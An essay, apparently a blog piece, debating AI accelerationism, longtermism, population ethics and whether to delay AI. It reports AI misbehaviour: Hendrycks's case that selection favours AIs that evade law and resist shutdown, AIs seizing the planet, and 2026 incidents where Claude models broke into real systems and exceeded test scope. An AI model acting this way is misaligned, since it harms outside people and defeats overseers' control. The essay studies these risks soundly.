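Verdon's view is closer to Page's. In the *Notes* he compares attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He adds that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks". That may be true, but a new species can branch off without the old one dying out. We also have no reason to welcome our own extinction just because we benefited from earlier ones.

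When Fridman asked whether he feared that AI would replace humans, Verdon answered that "we may dilute ourselves". Many workers might be AIs, he said, but people would gain far more growth and prosperity by combining with them. He thinks humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones, and live alongside AI that has no connection to biology. He suggested that Musk was hedging in the same way with Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Verdon thus expects people to remain, though in changed form and as a smaller share of the whole, and is not calling for human extinction.

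Astral Codex Ten doubts that humans will merge with AI by default. People may not want a merger just because it is possible, as nobody wants a sword implanted in their arm even though surgeons could do it. Implanting a calculator in someone's head is not much better than handing them one, and a true merger would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer belong to the same person. Chess also gives reason to doubt Verdon's forecast. For about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

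People may remain useful for longer in work that requires deciding what is worth doing than they did in chess, which has fixed rules and one goal. That is a reason to keep humans in charge, but it does not show that a merged mind would keep up with a purely artificial one.

There is a principled case for not minding if the successors are artificial. *A reflection on the posts I have written*, an essay by a defender of AI interests, argues that future AIs will quite likely matter morally, that being made of silicon rather than carbon is an arbitrary basis for discrimination, and that anyone who wants to treat AIs differently from humans should give a specific ethical reason.

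The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* takes the opposite view and makes keeping the future human a moral axiom. It argues that as civilisations move further from present-day humanity, we lose the ability to judge whether the lives in them are going well. For instance, it is unclear what murder would mean to a mind that can copy itself without limit. This is a good reason to be cautious about irreversible changes, but it does not show that such lives would be worthless, since a medieval peasant would also have struggled to judge ours.

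### Wolves, dogs and markets

The kind of successors people would get depends partly on what competition rewards. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Verdon that AI development resembles evolution but expects it to go badly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

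He also expects AIs to have large advantages over people. If a machine thought a million times faster than a human, each second of a conversation would give it the equivalent of 11 days to consider its reply. It could also copy itself perfectly, whereas people need about 20 years to raise and educate a replacement.

Selection would then favour what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends harm. For example, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. If careless companies use the first kind of AI and prosper, others will copy them.

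Fridman put this argument to Verdon, who answered that people exert their own selective pressure by running the AIs that are useful to them. Humans turned wolves into dogs in much the same way. He added that humans with AI are a powerful combination, and that he was not sure pure AI would displace it.

Customers do abandon products that fail them, and Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives favor safety, though he thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. But the comparison with wolves leaves out how much control the breeders had. People chose which dogs bred, and the dogs never became intelligent enough to take over that choice. AIs may come to design their own successors. The market also rewards an AI that only appears useful, or one that its owner depends on too much to switch off.

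Markets might not even need human customers. In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each could buy the other's output and grow indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander admits that the real economy is vastly more complicated, but the example shows that trade can continue without serving people.

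Even if markets tamed AI as thoroughly as Verdon hopes, there is no obvious reason to expect them to make it conscious. Customers pay for work, and they cannot see whether the system doing it feels anything. A company choosing between two equally capable systems might even prefer the one that feels nothing, because a conscious system could have a claim to rest or to refuse work. Wolves could already feel when people began to breed them, so domestication only had to preserve that. Verdon's market would have to produce feeling in AI, or at least not select against it.

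Unrestrained competition would not necessarily be good for conscious AIs either. Hendrycks accuses Page and like-minded technologists of confusing evolution with progress. Evolution often produces wasteful arms races, and he thinks it could leave AIs in permanent conflict with one another.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that he would want a successor to be conscious and to consist of distinct individuals rather than one hive mind. He also hopes it would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity, some of which might disappear if competition optimised the system for a single goal. Art seems the weakest of these requirements, since beings with rich and happy lives might have no use for anything we would recognise as music.

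Alexander adds that AIs should not take over by force. He imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He suspects that even Page would side with humanity. Defending ourselves would not be prejudice against another species, because the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property. The same reasoning would apply to conscious AIs that tried to seize the planet. Alexander could accept successors that met his conditions, but he does not expect them to appear by default. He thinks people should make them trustworthy before handing anything over.

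## Is more consciousness better, and would speed bring it about?

Even if AI could spread consciousness, either by being conscious itself or by carrying people to other planets, that would justify building it faster only if two other claims were true. A universe with more consciousness would have to be better, and building AI faster would have to make such a universe more likely.

### More minds and more understanding

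Musk's own reason for wanting more conscious beings is the practical one that together they would understand the universe better. Verdon gave Manifold a rough model of a similar idea, in which each intelligent mind has a small, random chance of a breakthrough at any moment, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of minds. If one physicist would need a thousand years on average to solve nuclear fusion, a thousand physicists would need about one year. This assumes that they work independently, but real researchers duplicate each other's efforts and often have to wait for experiments to finish.

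Most people who like Musk's slogan presumably think conscious lives are worth having for their own sake, not only for the understanding they produce. If understanding were all that mattered, a trillion miserable scientists would be better than a million happy ones.

### The total view

The total view is a formal version of that thought. It ranks worlds by the sum of the wellbeing in them, so an extra happy life is an improvement even if it helps nobody else. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, reasons similarly. He writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation that is "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to share such views and now attacks them, quotes this line in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

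On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with much better lives. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total wellbeing of one trillion, while 1.1 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 1.1 trillion.

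Digital minds could make the choice between a few rich lives and a huge number of faintly pleasant ones a practical decision. The owner of a data centre with a fixed power supply might be able to run either.

The alternatives have problems too. If we rank worlds by average wellbeing, adding a happy person makes the world worse whenever everyone else is slightly happier. If we count only lives above some threshold, adding people who are glad to be alive but fall just below it makes the world worse. Some philosophers therefore accept Parfit's conclusion and say that nobody can picture a trillion lives. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 colleagues, who disagree about much else in population ethics, published a joint statement that a theory should not be ruled out just because it implies Parfit's conclusion.

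People can want conscious life to survive without taking a side on whether more of it is better. But "scale" in Musk's slogan depends on something like the total view, because someone who thinks ten billion flourishing people are enough has no particular reason to want a trillion.

### Suffering in digital minds

The total view counts wellbeing, which can be negative, and more consciousness may mean more pain. If nine minds each have a wellbeing of +1 and a tenth has −10, the total is −1, and a trillion such groups would be a trillion times worse.

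In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. He fears that machines could suffer without their makers recognising it, and software is so easy to copy that one bad design could produce misery on an enormous scale.

One reply is that engineers could leave suffering out, or at least make it rarer than evolution did. Perhaps they could, but they would first have to know which mechanisms cause it. A more practical objection to a moratorium is that nobody can tell which research risks creating consciousness, so regulators would either ban very little or ban most of AI. A moratorium would also postpone any good digital lives, but people can create those later and cannot undo suffering that has already happened.

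Verdon doubts that suffering is the right thing to measure. He told Manifold that from the standpoint of physics it is "not even an objective thing". Yet he evidently thinks suffering matters, even if physics can't measure it. In the same interview he warned that his opponents might set up a regime that would cause "a lot of suffering", and said he would rather engineer settlers for life on Mars than let millions of badly adapted ones suffer and die.

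### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes what first looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that a computer built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. That gives

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

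If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means losing 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

Bostrom then argues that safety matters far more than speed, because an existential catastrophe would lose all these lives rather than a few years' worth. Let p be the chance that humanity eventually spreads through space, and T the number of good years it would then have. Suppose a delay of d years raises the chance by Δp. The delay is worthwhile if

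(p + Δp)(T − d) > pT, or d < ΔpT / (p + Δp)

If T is a billion years, Δp is one percentage point, and the final chance of success is close to 1, the longest worthwhile delay is 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. If the final chance is one half, the limit is 20 million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use Bostrom's phrase to mean the loss from never expanding at all.

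The sum depends on several assumptions, including that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this assumption undemanding, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not do so. Rich countries could afford to give their farm animals decent lives, and mostly do not.

The sum also gives future years nearly the same weight as present ones. If people discounted the future by 1% a year, each year of delay would reduce its value by 1%, so one percentage point of safety would justify waiting only about a year. Similarly, a civilisation that faced a 10% risk of extinction every century could expect to last about a thousand years, so one percentage point of safety would justify waiting about ten years. Bostrom's huge figure therefore depends on humanity becoming much safer once it has spread out, which is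 plausible but not certain.

Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, rather than to people who merely could exist. Bostrom accepts that speed matters more on this view, because advanced technology might arrive in time to save people who would otherwise die of old age. The investor Marc Andreessen similarly argues, in a manifesto that Truthdig quotes, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

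About 60 million people die each year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, removing that risk would justify a delay of about 16 months. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the justified delay would be about 13 years. This calculation treats all deaths alike, although extinction would kill children along with the old.

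This argument supports acceleration much better than the one about the stars, but it gives no weight to the trillions of new minds that are supposed to make expansion so valuable. If those minds count, a few years' delay hardly matters.

### The dangers of waiting

Accelerationists reply that waiting is risky too. According to Mollman, Musk warned Shapiro that humanity's window for settling other planets might close before long. That is a good reason to build rockets, but it is a reason to speed up AI only if AI's help with rockets would outweigh the danger it adds, since an AI catastrophe would also prevent settlement.

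Verdon asked Manifold's listeners to imagine two versions of Earth, one that keeps accelerating and can deflect an incoming asteroid, and one that has chosen stagnation and can't. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over a century. At that rate, a five-year delay adds about a 1 in 20 million chance of such a catastrophe. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 1 in 30 over the same period, so they would have been a stronger example for Verdon to use.

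Suppose each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk from causes other than AI. A five-year delay then adds about 0.5 points, and is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that. By Bostrom's reckoning, the five lost years themselves raise this threshold by only half a millionth of a percentage point. The 0.1 points should include only dangers that AI would have removed. If AI would leave the risk of pandemics unchanged, or make them easier to engineer, waiting for AI does not add that risk.

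The answer therefore depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Ord put the risk from AI at about 1 in 10 over the century, in which case a five-year delay would need to remove only a twentieth of that risk to be justified. If the risk is below 0.5%, even eliminating it would not justify a five-year delay. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at "zero or near zero", which would be too low to justify such a delay if he were right.

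On Manifold he argued that dwelling on doom makes it more likely, because people steer the world towards what they expect. He has some evidence for this. He says people worried about AI helped start the current race, because their vivid descriptions of powerful machines convinced founders that the machines were worth building. But optimistic visions can motivate founders too, and planning for a disaster, as cities do for fires, does not in itself cause it.

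Verdon most fears a large gap in AI power between one company or country and everyone else. He imagines a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, persuades people that they cannot be trusted with AI, and uses AI to manufacture their consent. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said. He also doubts a pause would work, because he thinks America and China would both continue developing AI in secret.

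A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so a cautious person should count it. If enforcing a pause raised the chance of one by a percentage point, the pause would have to cut the risk from AI by at least one additional point to compensate. But speed does not prevent power from concentrating either. Verdon complained that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, already seemed close to having the single dominant AI he fears, and it reached that position during a race, without a pause. He wants to spread the technology through open-source models and rival laboratories, which is a separate aim from making it advance faster. He now accepts a few broad rules from the top, much as a central bank sets one interest rate, though he wants no AI regulation until people better understand how the technology works.

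### What a delay could achieve

The best evidence for slowing down is how little developers can yet prove about the safety of their systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering its models up to July, argued that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

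The review was fairly quick and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the company's argument than about the models. Even so, safety that depends on limited ability will not last as ability grows, and ability may be growing fast. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the risk low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

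Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four actual failures, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An evaluator had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

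In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

An accelerationist can fairly answer that people discovered these failures by building capable models and testing them. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with weaker systems and less to learn from. But researchers can keep studying existing models without training stronger ones, and a delay would be most useful if they did. If everyone stopped all work for five years, the risk at the end might be much the same.

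Verdon does not rule out new policies. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a LessWrong post, paraphrases him as telling the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy that it was "far too early" for them. Leahy asked how anyone would know when it was time. As a test, the post suggests that if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft hacked its own computer instead, people would probably need to slow down and work out why. The incidents of 2026 are uncomfortably close to that, but less close than they sound, because the testers had asked these models to hack something.

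### Sharing the goal without the haste

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important concerns in ethics, often share Verdon's cosmic ambitions. Bostrom argued for caution in 2003, writing that utilitarians should above all "minimize existential risk". Few longtermists want technology to stop, and MacAskill, whom Truthdig quotes, fears that stagnation could itself raise the risk of extinction. Longtermists mostly want safety research to catch up with AI before it becomes too powerful to control.

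In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its size, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead in the right direction. His alternative to e/acc is d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants to speed up some technologies more than others, favouring those that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software.

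Under this approach, defences make a delay less risky. If better vaccines and similar measures halved the 0.1% annual risk, a five-year delay would need to cut AI risk by only about 0.25 percentage points to offset the risk of waiting. But defence is hard to tell from attack, because an AI that finds software flaws for the owner to fix can find the same flaws for a thief.

Buterin and Verdon debated their positions in March 2026. The summary of a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents d/acc as a more careful kind of acceleration, meant to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin considered AGI in eight years safer than AGI in four. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, though he wondered whether humanity could choose the slower path. By Bostrom's calculation, even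 a small gain in safety would far outweigh a 400-year delay. Buterin evidently cares a good deal about the people who would live and die during that time.

By late 2026, Mowshowitz was also arguing with people who fear AI more than Verdon does. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make a powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that people building something that might kill everyone should normally stop, though he notes that Alexander still supports a global pause.

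In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that every competitor thinks it is one of the good guys. He wants people to choose methods that would make the world better if everyone used them, and a race for dominance fails that test. Plan C also depends on a company's willingness to stop when it has a valuable product and rivals close behind. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he favours stronger defences and wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wider access would ease Verdon's fear of central control but make a global pause much harder to enforce.

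### One utopia or several?

Torres thinks these camps differ less than they suppose, and calls the quarrel between e/acc and longtermism a "family dispute". Both want a vast population, a civilisation that climbs the Kardashev scale, and conscious minds spread through space. Verdon and a co-author call the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group these ideas under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres considers accelerationists and longtermists equally dangerous, each in their own way, and says they differ mainly over the risk from AGI.

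Torres is largely right about the shared ambitions, but the disagreement about risk matters. Two people who want the same future should follow opposite policies if one puts the risk from AI at zero and the other at 10%.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts that these groups share assumptions. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common, starting with the belief that citizens should choose their leaders. But people can take part in a debate without accepting all its premises. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy, and some work on preventing pandemics and also pay for malaria nets.

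Torres also accuses longtermists of being willing to sacrifice living people for a distant paradise. Brennan answers that anyone who wants to limit climate change already asks people today to make sacrifices for those not yet born, and that the large funders in effective altruism still support projects for both groups. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about what utopia should look like. Torres has called for an end to economic growth, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and others who need advanced medicine to survive.

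That is a fair question for Torres, but a person can value hospitals and still object to a few technologists choosing humanity's future. Brennan partly agrees and wants the discussion to include more "people who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".
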